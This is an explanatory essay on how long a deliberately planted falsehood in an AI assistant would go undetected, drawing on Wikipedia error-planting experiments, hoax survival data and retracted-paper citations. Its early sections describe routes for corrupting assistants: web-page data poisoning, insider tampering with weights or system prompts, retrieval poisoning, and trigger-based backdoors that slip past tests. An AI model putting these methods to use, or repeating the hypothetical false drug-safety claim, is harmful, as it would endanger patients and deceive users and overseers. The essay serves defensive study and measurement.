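# How long subtle factual corruption in a trusted AI assistant would go undetected

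## What corruption and detection mean here

Factual corruption of an AI assistant is a deliberate change that makes the assistant state particular falsehoods while otherwise working normally. An attacker can corrupt an assistant by data poisoning (putting chosen content into the text a model learns from) or by tampering (changing the finished system directly). Very many people ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude medical, legal and school questions, so one planted falsehood can reach many of them.

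Clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, a common cholesterol medicine. When the two are taken together, simvastatin builds up in the blood, and in some patients this breaks down muscle and harms the kidneys. Drug labels prohibit the combination. Suppose someone has altered a popular assistant so that it says, as fluently as usual, that a short course of the two together is safe. Nothing else has changed, so the assistant still writes working code and answers questions about other antibiotics correctly.

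The mistake might go unnoticed for a long time. Most patients who followed the advice would come to no harm, and a doctor who treated one who was harmed would have no particular reason to ask about a chatbot. Pharmacists would spot the mistake at once, but they seldom need to ask a chatbot this kind of question.

### How an assistant comes to state a fact

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that writes by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. The model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when the developer collects an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the sources as the public internet, material from partner companies, and whatever users, human trainers and researchers supply. The weights don't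 store copies of these texts. The information behind the assistant's answers about simvastatin is spread across billions of numbers, and there is no list of its claims for an editor to proofread. The model also chooses words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

Pretraining is the route open to outsiders, who need only place text on the web where a developer's crawler will collect it, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes. They don't need to own the site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) looks at comments under other people's pages. Developers filter what they collect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model mentions the removal of duplicates and automatic classification. OpenAI screens out spam, hate speech and adult material, but a calm, grammatical,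 false sentence about an antibiotic fits none of those categories.

Replacing the model does not reliably remove a falsehood of this kind. Even a successor trained from scratch learns from much of the same internet, so a page that is still online can be collected again. Developers may also reuse old collections. According to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, the company has been gathering data since about 2018, so one planted page could end up in the training data for several generations of models.

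After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training, in which people write example answers and rate the system's attempts. To corrupt this stage, an attacker needs some access to the developer's pipeline, such as that of a data supplier, an employee, or a contractor on one of the outside platforms through which Anthropic engages workers to compare and test answers. A falsehood introduced this way disappears when the model is retired, unless the developer trains the successor on the same examples. Both companies also train on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, so a corrupted model could in principle pass its falsehood to the next one.

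The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that somebody with the right access can alter. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), that person might be a supply-chain attacker who tampers with a model or its software before delivery, or an insider with privileged access to prompts, data stores, model versions and deployment settings. An altered file stops having an effect once the developer retires it, unless a later model starts from the same weights. A change to the serving software, the code that runs the model and delivers its answers, can easily outlast several models because developers don't rewrite that code for each release.

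An assistant can also get facts from its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that this text supplies up-to-date information and that the company revises it periodically. One such text, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), contains a short notice that the company suspended access to two newer models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. Those events came after Opus 5's training ended, so the notice is the model's only source for them, and the model has instructions to confirm them when asked. A false sentence in the system prompt could lead the model to present it as fact in the same way. It would take effect for every user at once and would be gone as soon as somebody deleted it. It might also survive a change of model, because developers carry much of the text over from one release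 to the next.

Outsiders can monitor part of this route. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026) describes an automatic daily job that compares each system prompt Anthropic publishes with the previous one. He also found that Anthropic leaves important portions unpublished, and Anthropic confirms that it does not release the versions used in chats with web search turned on.

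The last route is retrieval. Many assistants look up web pages or documents while they answer, so they can repeat a falsehood that isn't stored in the model. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described a harmless case. He published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on his own little-read website, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating it. Replacing the model doesn't fix this, because the new one will read the same page. But the answer often includes a link, and the assistant stops repeating the falsehood once the page is gone.

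Retrieval can also hide a falsehood planted in training. Anthropic's instructions for Opus 5 tell the model to look up the product's official label before giving a parent the dose of an over-the-counter children's medicine, and never to give a number from memory. Under that rule, a false dose could remain in the weights for as long as the model is in use without ever reaching a parent. The rule does not cover an adult who asks about simvastatin.

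### Planted falsehoods and ordinary errors

AI assistants make factual errors even when nobody has tampered with them. These errors, often called hallucinations, can come from gaps in what the model learned and also, as *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out, from noisy or contaminated training data. A planted falsehood differs in that somebody put it there deliberately. The two can be worded identically, so a reader who catches a false statement can't tell which kind it is.

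This matters for detection because a planted error is hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. The corruption is also small, which makes it harder to detect. The American standards institute NIST (2025) separates availability poisoning, which damages a model's performance overall, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output in a small number of cases. Availability poisoning is usually noticed because the model's ordinary performance scores fall. One false answer about simvastatin would lower a model's score on a 10,000-question test by a hundredth of a percentage point, and only if the test asked about simvastatin.

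Some planted falsehoods are harder to find because they appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, which is a particular word or situation. Early experiments used odd strings such as "cf". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes how triggers have since broadened to properties of a text, such as its syntax, that no search for a fixed word will find. It also covers attacks that leave the prompt unchanged and cause bad behaviour on a chosen set of ordinary inputs. A falsehood planted this way is untriggered and appears whenever its subject comes up.

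The simvastatin answer is untriggered, so anyone who thinks to ask about those two drugs can expose it. So can a direct question test, which puts the question to the model and marks the answer. If the attacker had tied the falsehood to a trigger, such as questions in Portuguese, an English test would return the correct answer every time and the developer would conclude that nothing was wrong. The trigger would also limit the falsehood's reach, since only people whose prompts contained it would see the false answer. Even an untriggered falsehood stays hidden for as long as nobody asks about its subject.

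### Five events that "detected" can mean

Suppose the corrupted assistant goes into service on day 0. On day 3, a hospital pharmacist asks it about the two drugs, sees that the answer is wrong, and closes the window. One user has now noticed the error, but nobody else knows about it.

On day 40, a nursing student clicks thumbs-down and writes a two-sentence complaint. The developer now has a report, among a great many others, and an employee reaches it on day 70. She asks the assistant the same question a dozen times, because its answers vary, and gets the dangerous answer nine times. She checks it against the label and confirms the error. She files it as a hallucination, which is the sensible guess.

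Five days later the company adds a line to its app's system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and the false answer disappears from the app but persists elsewhere. Other firms build the same model into their own products through a separate channel, the API, and Anthropic, for example, does not apply updates to its app's system prompt there. The student's classmates have also copied the answer into their notes.

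On day 300 a researcher finds the same false sentence on forty web pages, all from the same week. The developer recognises only then that the error was deliberate.

So the falsehood went undetected for 3, 40, 70 or 300 days, depending on whether "detection" means noticing, reporting, confirmation or recognition. If it means correction everywhere, the falsehood is still undetected. These events can also happen in a different order, since a developer's own test might confirm the error before any user notices it. A new model might also happen to get the answer right, which would end the falsehood without anyone detecting it.

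Recognising an error as part of an attack matters when the attacker has planted several falsehoods, because the developer then looks for the others instead of fixing a single answer as if it were a hallucination. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack back to the training data responsible, but it can begin only after somebody has realised that there was an attack.

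### Survival time, detection rate and censoring

The survival time of a falsehood is the time from its introduction to its detection. This figure means little until we specify which event counts as detection. An invented example shows how to use such figures and how easily they mislead.

An investigator plants ten errors in a reference work on the same day and watches for 100 days. An error counts as detected when a reader reports it. Readers report seven of the errors, on days 1, 2, 4, 9, 15, 30 and 49. The other three are still unreported on day 100, when the investigator stops watching.

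Averaging only the seven known times gives just under 16 days, which is far too low because it leaves out the errors that lasted longest. Those errors' survival times are censored, meaning that observation stopped before the errors were detected, so we know only that each time exceeds 100 days. Recording them as exactly 100 days would also make the average too low.

A better method is to count error-days, where one error that goes undetected for one day makes one error-day. The seven detected errors contribute 110 error-days and the three undetected ones 300, for a total of 410. Seven detections in 410 error-days give a detection rate of about 1.7% a day. This rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that a still-undetected error will be detected on any given day. If the rate h were constant, errors would go undetected for an average of 1/h days, here about 59, and the share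 still undetected after t days would be (1 − h)^t.

But the rate in this example is not constant.

| Period | Error-days | Detections | Detection rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 15 | 106 | 5 | 4.7% |
| Days 15 to 100 | 304 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Whole period | 410 | 7 | 1.7% |

Readers caught half of the errors in the first 15 days, and after that the rate dropped to about a seventh of what it had been. Readers may have lost interest, or they may have caught the easy errors early and left the hard ones. The figures don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for planted falsehoods because a competent attacker would choose errors that are hard to catch. The figures also don't show whether the three remaining errors will last another month or another twenty years.

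A historian who arrived later with only the list of reports would see seven errors with an average life of 16 days and would not know that three more exist. This is worse than censoring, where the investigator at least knows how many errors are missing an end date.

### Why the evidence comes from other settings

Nobody has run the investigator's experiment on a major assistant. A researcher would have to plant falsehoods in a system that patients and pupils rely on, without telling anyone. Nobody can count past successful attacks either, because those that went unrecognised were never recorded as attacks.

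An error counts as detected here when the developer confirms it. If the developer depends on users to find errors, the detection rate is roughly the number of people who meet the falsehood each day, multiplied by the chance that a given person notices it, the chance that someone who notices reports it, and the chance that the developer confirms the report. Evidence is available for these factors separately. Studies of people reading wrong answers help estimate the chance of noticing. Incidents in deployed assistants provide evidence about reporting and how fast companies act, though they lean towards errors conspicuous enough to make the news.

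Errors in encyclopaedias can be timed from insertion to correction. An experimenter who plants errors knows exactly when they were added, but usually has to remove them after a short while, so the experiment can't show how long the remaining ones would have lasted. Records of encyclopaedia hoaxes cover much longer periods, but they include only the hoaxes that someone eventually found. In both cases every reader sees the same page and can correct it, so a reader can notice, report and fix an error in a single edit. An assistant gives each user a private answer, and only the developer can change the system.

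Poisoning experiments on language models can show whether a small amount of planted text is enough to change an answer, and whether the change survives later training. They don't involve members of the public who could notice the falsehood. Tests of detection methods cover the remaining case, where the developer searches for the falsehood and finds it before any user complains.

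## Experiments that planted errors in Wikipedia

Anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, changes usually appear immediately, and the site keeps a dated record of every edit, so it is easy to plant a falsehood there and time its removal. A few people have done this, with results ranging from three hours to more than two months.

### Halavais and the trail between edits

In August 2004 a newspaper columnist in Syracuse, New York, warned readers against relying on Wikipedia. The website Techdirt responded with a challenge to insert an error and see how long it lasted. Alexander Halavais, an academic at the University at Buffalo, took it up. He first added a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse and served on its city council, according to a report in the local Post-Standard quoted on Wikipedia's *Criticisms* page. The claim lasted about an hour and a half.

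Halavais planted one error in each of 13 Wikipedia articles. One error credited a Disney film with an Oscar for editing that it never won, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick*. He expected most of the errors to survive the two weeks he had allowed, but editors removed all of them within three hours. Willison (2004) linked to the test on 31 August 2004, in *31st August 2004*, though many accounts of it date from 2006, when The Chronicle of Higher Education retold the story.

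The errors were removed quickly largely because of how Wikipedia's volunteers work. The Chronicle's report, which the writing teacher Jerz quotes, credits editors who regularly check a public list of recent changes. *Wikipedia and Worth* (Crawford, 2004) adds that volunteers keep watchlists of articles they care about, and that an editor who finds one bad edit can easily look up everything else from the same internet address. An editor who doubted any one of Halavais's 13 changes could therefore easily find the other 12, however plausible they were, so the 13 removals may reflect little more than one discovery. CommerceNet records that Halavais also announced the test on his blog while the errors were still in place, so some editors may have gone looking for them.

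Another test that September had the opposite result. In *Wikipedia != Authoritative?*, Frozen North reported inserting five errors over five days, all of which lasted until the tester removed them. A commenter objected that some had been up for only 20 hours, on pages that few people were likely to have read in that time.

### Magnus's fibs about philosophers

The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to keep this trail from deciding the result by varying the internet addresses he used, although some of his false claims still shared one. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) examined how often editors quickly correct small inaccurate changes. In November and December 2007, Magnus added fibs of one or two sentences to articles about dead philosophers, then removed any that remained after about 48 hours.

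Magnus, in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, lists 36 fibs with their outcomes. Editors removed 15, flagged three as doubtful but left them on the page, and did nothing about the other 18 in the time allowed. A selection gives the flavour:

| Subject | Fib | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kierkegaard | A wild dog mauled him as a boy | Removed after 2 minutes |
| Turing | He suffered from gout | Removed after 1 hour 24 minutes |
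| Hegel | He ran naked through the house, chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin | Removed after 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Boethius | He lost two fingers as a child | Removed after 21 hours 9 minutes |
| Malebranche | Pierre Gassendi was his tutor | Flagged after 45 hours 27 minutes |
| Kant | His friends passed round his much-admired poems | Not caught |
| Popper | He said that milking a cow prepares the mind for philosophy | Not caught |
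| McTaggart | He owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose | Not caught |

There is no obvious pattern in the wording of the fibs that survived. Editors removed the one about Turing's gout but not the one about McTaggart's sword. A philosopher's fame gave an article little protection either, since the fibs about Descartes, Hume, Kant, Nietzsche and Russell were all still there after the 48 hours.

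Some editors removed a fib without deciding that it was false. One deleted a claim that colleagues had nicknamed Heidegger "Edmund II", saying it gave "undue weight to trivial assertion". The editor who removed a fib about Foucault's paintings sent a standard warning about adding material without a reliable source. These editors were enforcing rules about what belongs in an article, which they could do without knowing anything about Heidegger or Foucault, and they might well have deleted a true sentence for the same reasons.

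Finding one fib also led editors to others, despite Magnus's precautions. One editor removed the fibs about Kierkegaard and Mill and sent increasingly stern warnings to the address they came from. Magnus waited about an hour and a half, then added a claim that Mill had had an affair with a chambermaid, which the same editor also removed. Another editor undid the fibs about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green, each about five hours after Magnus had added it. A third, whose profile was mostly about patrolling for vandalism, removed those about Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas in the order Magnus had entered them.

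These three editors account for nine of the 15 removals. Malcolm and Green are fairly obscure, and the fibs about several comparably obscure philosophers, such as Salomon Maimon and Arthur Prior, survived. An editor might never have checked the fib about Malcolm's orchids without first doubting the one about Santayana's cycling tour.

Removals by association are poor evidence of what would happen to a lone falsehood, so Magnus also gave an adjusted figure of 36%. Without the adjustment, editors removed 42% of the fibs, and removed or flagged 50%. In a rough recount that treats each of the three runs as one fib, these shares fall to 30% removed (nine of 30) and 40% removed or flagged (12 of 30).

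Thirteen of the 15 removals came within six hours, and none came after the first day. Counting flags as detections, the detection rate for each hour a fib stood was about 8.6% in the first six hours and 0.5% from then until the 48-hour limit. All three runs fell in the early period, but if each run is counted once, the early rate is still about 5% an hour, roughly ten times the later one.

Later detection can be accidental, as with the fib that Hume had wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol. Nearly 52 hours after Magnus inserted it, an unrelated vandal filled part of the article with sexual nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism at once and, two minutes later, marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation. Magnus counted the fib as not fixed because the flag came after the time limit.

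### The repetition in 2022

Although Wikipedia and its community had changed a good deal in 15 years, Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results". According to Bayer's *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia*, Magnus reused 33 of the old fibs word for word, without citations, between July and November 2022. This time he inserted them one at a time and from various addresses, which made them much harder for editors to trace. Editors corrected 12 of the 33 (36%) within 48 hours, the same percentage as the adjusted figure from 2007.

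The exact match is partly luck. With only 33 fibs, a result of 36% is consistent with a true rate from about 22% to 53%. Reusing the fibs may also have made them easier to catch, because Magnus had published the originals, and an editor who searched for a suspicious sentence could have found it labelled as false. Still, agreement between two tests so far apart makes it fairly safe to conclude that a small, unsourced falsehood on a page of this sort is more likely than not to survive its first two days.

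### Kohs's longer test

Gregory Kohs, a former Wikipedia editor, let his errors stand for much longer. He planted misinformation in 30 articles, and in 63% of cases it lasted for weeks or months, according to his own report, reproduced by Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist [Read Responsibly]*. A Washington Post article that IOL ran as *Hoax lasts 9 years 9 months 3 days* puts the number of articles at 31 and adds that editors had still not found half of the errors after more than two months. The two survival rates are compatible, since an error could last several weeks and still be caught within two months.

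Some of these errors were ridiculous, such as the claim in the article on inflammation that the pain comes from the body's release of rhyolite, a volcanic rock. Kohs estimated that more than 125,000 readers had viewed this claim and two others in just over six weeks. If none of those views led to a correction, the chance that a given view would lead to one was probably below one in 40,000. That figure is not typical, because Kohs picked these three errors after they had survived, and many visitors would not have read as far as the false sentence.

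Kohs was active on Wikipediocracy, a website critical of Wikipedia, so he was not a neutral investigator. He told the Post that his test showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it was unfair to call Wikipedia self-correcting. The hostility was mutual, and a passage in The Signpost (2015), Wikipedia's own newspaper, accused Wikipediocracy's users of nursing grudges for years. Kolbe (2015), in *UK political editing; hoaxes; net neutrality*, called the test a "breaching experiment", one that breaks a community's rules to see how it reacts.

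Kohs's views weaken the 63% as an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole, though the errors did survive. He chose both the articles and the errors, and a critic who wants errors to last can pick pages that few knowledgeable people watch. The Post noticed that editors corrected an error about an obscure canal in New York but missed ones about Ecuadorian customs, Indian legends and Japanese history. It attributed this to the editors being mostly young, white, Western men. Magnus argues that Wikipedia's entries vary too much in quality to treat as one population, so his own results may not extend beyond entries on philosophers.

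Kohs had removed his own errors from eight of the 30 articles when an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then began restoring the errors, reasoning that a blocked user's edits must be reverted on sight. Judging edits by their author had helped Wikipedia against Halavais, but here it undid corrections.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Falsehoods | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
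| Halavais, 2004 | 13 | Two weeks planned | All removed within three hours |
| Frozen North, 2004 | 5 | 20 hours to 5 days | None removed |
| Magnus, 2007 | 36 | About 48 hours | 42% removed, 36% after adjustment |
| Magnus, 2022 | 33 | 48 hours | 36% corrected |
| Kohs, 2015 | 30 or 31 | More than two months | 63% lasted weeks or months |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because errors are more likely to be caught when they are new. People who check new edits catch a good share of the bad ones within hours. An error that gets past them stays until someone happens to read it, doubts it and takes the trouble to act. The Post counted about 12,000 veteran editors for 4.8 million English articles, or 400 articles each, so nobody is carefully rereading most of them.

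Magnus's tests measure only how well the patrol catches new errors, because he removed the fibs that got past it. Kohs's test covers some of the later period, and combining the two gives a very rough idea of how much detection slows. If 64% of falsehoods survive two days, as in Magnus's repetition, and half survive two months, as in Kohs's test, the detection rate would average about 20% a day over the first two days and about 0.4% a day over the rest of the two months. The samples are small and the subjects differ, so the second number could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Even in Kohs's test, about half of the errors outlasted the test, so their full survival times are unknown.

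The slower rate is more relevant to an AI assistant. The early catches of Magnus's errors depended on a public list of changes, and there is no such list for a model's weights. When a new model comes out, all of its answers are new at once, and nothing marks the one about simvastatin as the work of an outsider. Outsiders can, however, compare versions of published system prompts. In *It took me years to write it*, a blog post about repeating the experiment, Magnus cites a related observation from a talk by Jim Hendler, that Wikipedia changed its culture and practices in response to worries about its accuracy. Magnus adds that ChatGPT does not have culture and practices in the same way.

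Finding one planted falsehood would help the developer find others only if the developer could connect them, for instance through web pages by the same author. This method would not expose a falsehood planted by an attacker who planted only one.

### What experimenters may plant

These tests deceive readers who never agreed to take part, and they take up volunteers' time. CommerceNet admired the speed of the corrections in Halavais's test but called vandalising Wikipedia this way "a terrible idea". Years later, a reader's letter in Silicon Valley Watcher (*A reader writes internet research ethics org appoints a Wikipedia vandal*) objected that the Association of Internet Researchers, an organisation concerned with research ethics, had chosen Halavais as its vice-president.

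Magnus kept the harm small by choosing trivial claims about people long dead and by limiting how long they stood. Without such a time limit, Kohs's errors reached a large audience, and he then lost the ability to remove them. *WikipediaBot* (2020) describes software for subtly altering articles, but the researchers made no live edits because they would not deface Wikipedia without coordinating with its security team. They suggest that future tests use articles about fictional universes and count how many later edits a page receives before somebody corrects the error. That count would distinguish errors that many editors overlooked from errors on pages that nobody had edited.

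The same restraint prevents experiments on the most important cases. A responsible experimenter can't leave a false drug interaction in a popular article for a year to see who notices, so the measured times come from errors about cowsheds, swords and gout. A dangerous medical claim might be corrected sooner because more people would care about it, or last longer because fewer readers could recognise the mistake.

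## Records of hoaxes and errors in reference works

Kohs's test, the longest of the Wikipedia experiments, ran for a little over two months. Hoaxers have no reason to remove their fabrications, some of which have stayed in Wikipedia for more than ten years.

### How long hoax articles last

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) provides the largest set of timings, covering 21,218 hoax articles on the English Wikipedia. Each was a whole article about something invented, such as "Balboa Creole French", a language supposedly spoken on an island in California. An article counted as a hoax if an editor flagged it as one and other editors then agreed to delete it.

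Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles in a process called patrol. They reach 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured survival time from this first check until somebody flagged the article. Other editors later confirmed the suspicion, usually quickly, since 88% of the deleted articles were gone within a day of the flag.

Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the first check, which in practice means during the check. After that, they flagged hoaxes much more slowly. The daily rates below are rough because they come from rounded percentages.

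| Time since first check | Hoaxes still unflagged | Average detection rate per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8% | 92% |
| 1 week | 6% | About 5% |
| 1 month | 4% | About 2% |
| 1 year | About 1% | 0.3% to 0.4% |

A hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, compared with about 1% for a new hoax. Of 1,000 new hoaxes, editors would flag 920 on the first day. Of the remaining 80, half would last at least another month, and 18%, or about 14, would last at least another year.

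These figures also rule out a constant detection rate. If the 80 had kept halving every month, fewer than one in 4,000 would have been left after a year. For the rest of the first year, Kumar and colleagues' figures imply a rate close to the 0.4% a day that Magnus's and Kohs's tests together suggest for small errors that survive two days, although detection of the hoax articles took longer to slow to that rate.

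### Easy hoaxes and hard ones

As an invented example shows, a mix of easy and hard cases could produce this falling rate even if no hoax became harder to find.

Suppose 100 hoaxes have survived their first day. 54 of them are hard to detect, and editors have a 0.3% chance of catching each one on any given day. The other 46 are easier, with a 12% chance a day. These chances never change. After a month about 50 hoaxes are left, and all but one are hard. After a year 18 are left. The overall detection rate falls from nearly 6% a day at the start to about 0.5% after a month, and keeps falling towards 0.3%, only because editors have already caught the easy ones.

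This example matches the real figures for the extra month and the extra year, and comes close for the first week. It predicts that editors would catch 6% on the second day, but they caught 10%, so real hoaxes must have more than two levels of difficulty.

The detection rate would also fall if hoaxes became harder to find with age, perhaps because editors rarely look at old pages or because other websites have copied the claim. Survival figures can't separate the two explanations, and both probably contribute. If an attacker planted only falsehoods that were hard to detect, the detection rate would be low from the start. At 0.3% a day, half of them would still be undetected after about seven and a half months.

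Kumar and colleagues also compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day, with genuine articles and with failed hoaxes, which patrollers had caught at once. The successful hoaxes were long, with a median of 134 words against 71 for genuine articles. They also looked like genuine articles, typically with 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, compared with 12 for genuine articles and none for failed hoaxes.

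Editors sometimes flagged genuine articles by mistake, and these also tended to have few links. Patrollers apparently relied heavily on whether a page looked like a normal Wikipedia page. That habit catches careless hoaxers, but it doesn't help with an assistant, which formats false answers the same way as true ones.

### Popular hoaxes lasted nearly as long as obscure ones

If every view of a hoax carried the same small chance of exposing it, a hoax with ten times the traffic would last a tenth as long on average, and popular and obscure hoaxes would be exposed after about the same total number of views.

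Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction on the 1,175 hoaxes that had lasted at least a week, and it failed. Hoaxes that lasted longer also collected more views in total. Before anyone flagged them, 375 had more than 1,000 views, and 24 of those had more than 10,000. Hoaxes with more views per day did tend to be flagged sooner, but the correlation was only −0.23, where −1 would mean that the page with the most daily views was always flagged first and 0 would mean no relation.

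The true relation may be somewhat stronger. The comparison leaves out every hoax that was caught within a week, including any that readers exposed quickly because the page was busy. Most of the remaining pages were also quiet, with a median of three views a day, so traffic varied little among them.

Even so, the result suggests that we shouldn't assume every falsehood in an AI assistant has the same chance of being noticed, because that chance evidently varies a great deal. Ten thousand people could read the false claim that clarithromycin and simvastatin are safe together without any of them recognising the error, whereas readers would notice a false date for Christmas within hours. A large audience shortens the time to detection only if it includes people who can recognise the particular mistake.

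### The hoaxes that nobody has found

Kumar and colleagues' data include only hoaxes that editors had already exposed. Leaving out undetected hoaxes has little effect on the first-day figure but could greatly affect the later ones. About 1,700 of the known hoaxes survived their first day, and about 300 of those lasted at least another year. If another 300 equally old hoaxes were still undetected, the share of all hoaxes caught on the first day would drop only from 92% to 91%, but the chance that a first-day survivor would last at least another year would rise from 18% to 30%.

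The data also make survival times look too short because they omit long-lived hoaxes from the last few years before the cut-off. A hoax created a month before the researchers collected their data could appear there only if somebody had caught it within that month.

The longest known survival time for a hoax on Wikipedia has also kept growing. In 2015 the record was nine years and nine months, and by August 2020 it was 14 years and nine months. In 2026 an editor exposed an invented American composer whose biography had been up for more than 17 years. Wikipedia began only in 2001, so no hoax could have set these records much earlier, and they reflect the site's age as much as how long a hoax can last.

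The data also leave out single false facts in otherwise accurate articles, which are a closer match for a planted falsehood in an assistant. Kumar and colleagues excluded them because Wikipedia has no tag for marking one sentence as false. Such facts are likely to be harder to find than whole hoax articles. No library has an invented composer's scores and no other article mentions him, whereas a false sentence about a real antibiotic is surrounded by true sentences with good references. But few people ever look up a composer who didn't exist, and an article on a common drug has many knowledgeable readers.

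### Citations to retracted papers

When a journal retracts a scientific paper, formally withdrawing it because of a mistake, misconduct or another serious problem, it publishes a dated notice. From that date, any Wikipedia article that cites the paper without a warning contains an error that anyone could look up, even if no editor has noticed it. Researchers can therefore count the errors that editors never fixed, which removes the worst bias in the hoax records.

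Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers by matching a database of retractions against the full editing history of 900 Wikipedia articles. For 28% of these citations, the article mentioned the retraction from the start. Editors had added 608 of the others before the retraction and 237 after it without warning the reader. The researchers excluded 83 citations that editors had fixed before the journal retracted the paper, and measured how long the remaining 762 went uncorrected.

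By October 2024 editors had corrected 484 of these and left 278 as they were. The survival times of those 278 are censored, and Shi and colleagues used a standard method that allows for this. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. One citation had gone uncorrected for more than 16 years when the study ended. The fields differed widely:

| Field of the retracted paper | Citations | Median time to correction |
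|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 days (2 years) |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 days (5 years) |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 days (7.4 years) |

Medical citations were corrected slowly even though Wikipedia has an organised group of volunteers who look after its medical articles. Shi and colleagues suggest that these volunteers have more old sources than they can keep checking. Citations were corrected faster if the paper had drawn more attention on Twitter before its retraction, and more slowly if other scientists had cited it often, perhaps because editors hesitated to remove such papers. The number of people who had edited an article made no detectable difference, much as traffic made little difference to the hoaxes.

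The median is too long to use directly as an estimate of how long a falsehood goes unnoticed. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only when an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the text. A note in the list of references didn't count, so someone may have noticed the problem years before the recorded correction. The sentence in the article may also still be true after the paper it cites is retracted. If other studies support it, an editor could reasonably take longer to correct the citation.

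In one respect, though, these errors were unusually easy to find, because each had a public notice and a free database listed them all. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Michigan, points out that under 0.1% of the scientific papers it cites are retracted, and says that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right". Shi answers that the low share only reflects how rare retractions are. Shi has the stronger argument about detection, since a small number of errors doesn't show that editors find them quickly. The drug label that forbids taking simvastatin with clarithromycin is public too, but people will catch a false answer with it only if they check the answer against the label.

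### Who finally noticed

Unlike the averages, individual cases show how people come to notice an old falsehood. The cases below are famous mostly for how long they lasted, so their survival times are not typical.

| Falsehood | Time in place | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| John Seigenthaler as a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations (Wikipedia) | 120 days | Somebody replaced the article with his official biography |
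| "Dord", a word for density (Webster's dictionary) | About 5 years | An editor saw that the entry had no etymology |
| "Brazilian aardvark", a name for the coati (Wikipedia) | 6 years | A magazine article revealed the joke |
| Joe Streater's part in a basketball scandal (Wikipedia) | 6 years | A former player wrote to a journalist |
| Jar'Edo Wens, an Aboriginal god (Wikipedia) | 9 years 9 months | A reader could not find him in books on Aboriginal religion |
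| Alan MacMasters, inventor of the toaster (Wikipedia) | 10 years | A schoolboy thought the photograph looked edited |
| Mustelodon, a fossil mammal (Wikipedia) | 14 years 9 months | A volunteer interested in palaeontology grew suspicious |

A false biography of the retired journalist John Seigenthaler appeared on Wikipedia on 26 May 2005. Three days later, a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" in the sentence just before the accusation against him, but left the accusation in place. According to The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), nobody edited the page again until 23 September, when an unnamed editor replaced the whole text and called the old version "bogus".

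Seigenthaler (2005), in *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, gives the commonly quoted figure of 132 days. The live page carried the accusation for 120 days, but his count runs to early October, when an administrator erased the old text from the page's history. Two other websites had copied the biography automatically and kept it for another three weeks.

Editors came across the Jar'Edo Wens page several times before it was deleted. According to a Washington Post article reprinted by IOL, one editor fixed its grammar in 2006, and another marked it as lacking sources three years later. In November 2014, an anonymous user tagged it as a possible hoax after failing to find the god in several reliable works. Editors did not delete the page until 3 March 2015.

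*The longest-running hoax* (Enwebb, 2020) describes a much longer delay, for an article about a made-up animal called Mustelodon. In September 2008, less than three years after the article was created, an editor proposed deleting it because no scientific publication seemed to mention the animal. The editor was right, but another editor cancelled the proposal without giving a reason, and the article stayed for nearly 12 more years. In August 2020 a volunteer became suspicious, and others worked out that the site of the supposed discovery, near Panama's "northern border", could not exist, because Panama has sea to its north. The developer of an AI assistant could similarly leave corruption undetected for years by dismissing one accurate complaint.

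Professional editors can also miss accidental errors. The 1934 edition of Webster's New International Dictionary listed "dord" as a word for density in physics and chemistry. A chemistry editor had sent in a card explaining that "D or d" could stand for density, and the staff filed it among the words instead of the abbreviations. In 1939 an editor noticed that the entry had no etymology and investigated. The publisher could correct later printings, but not the copies already sold.

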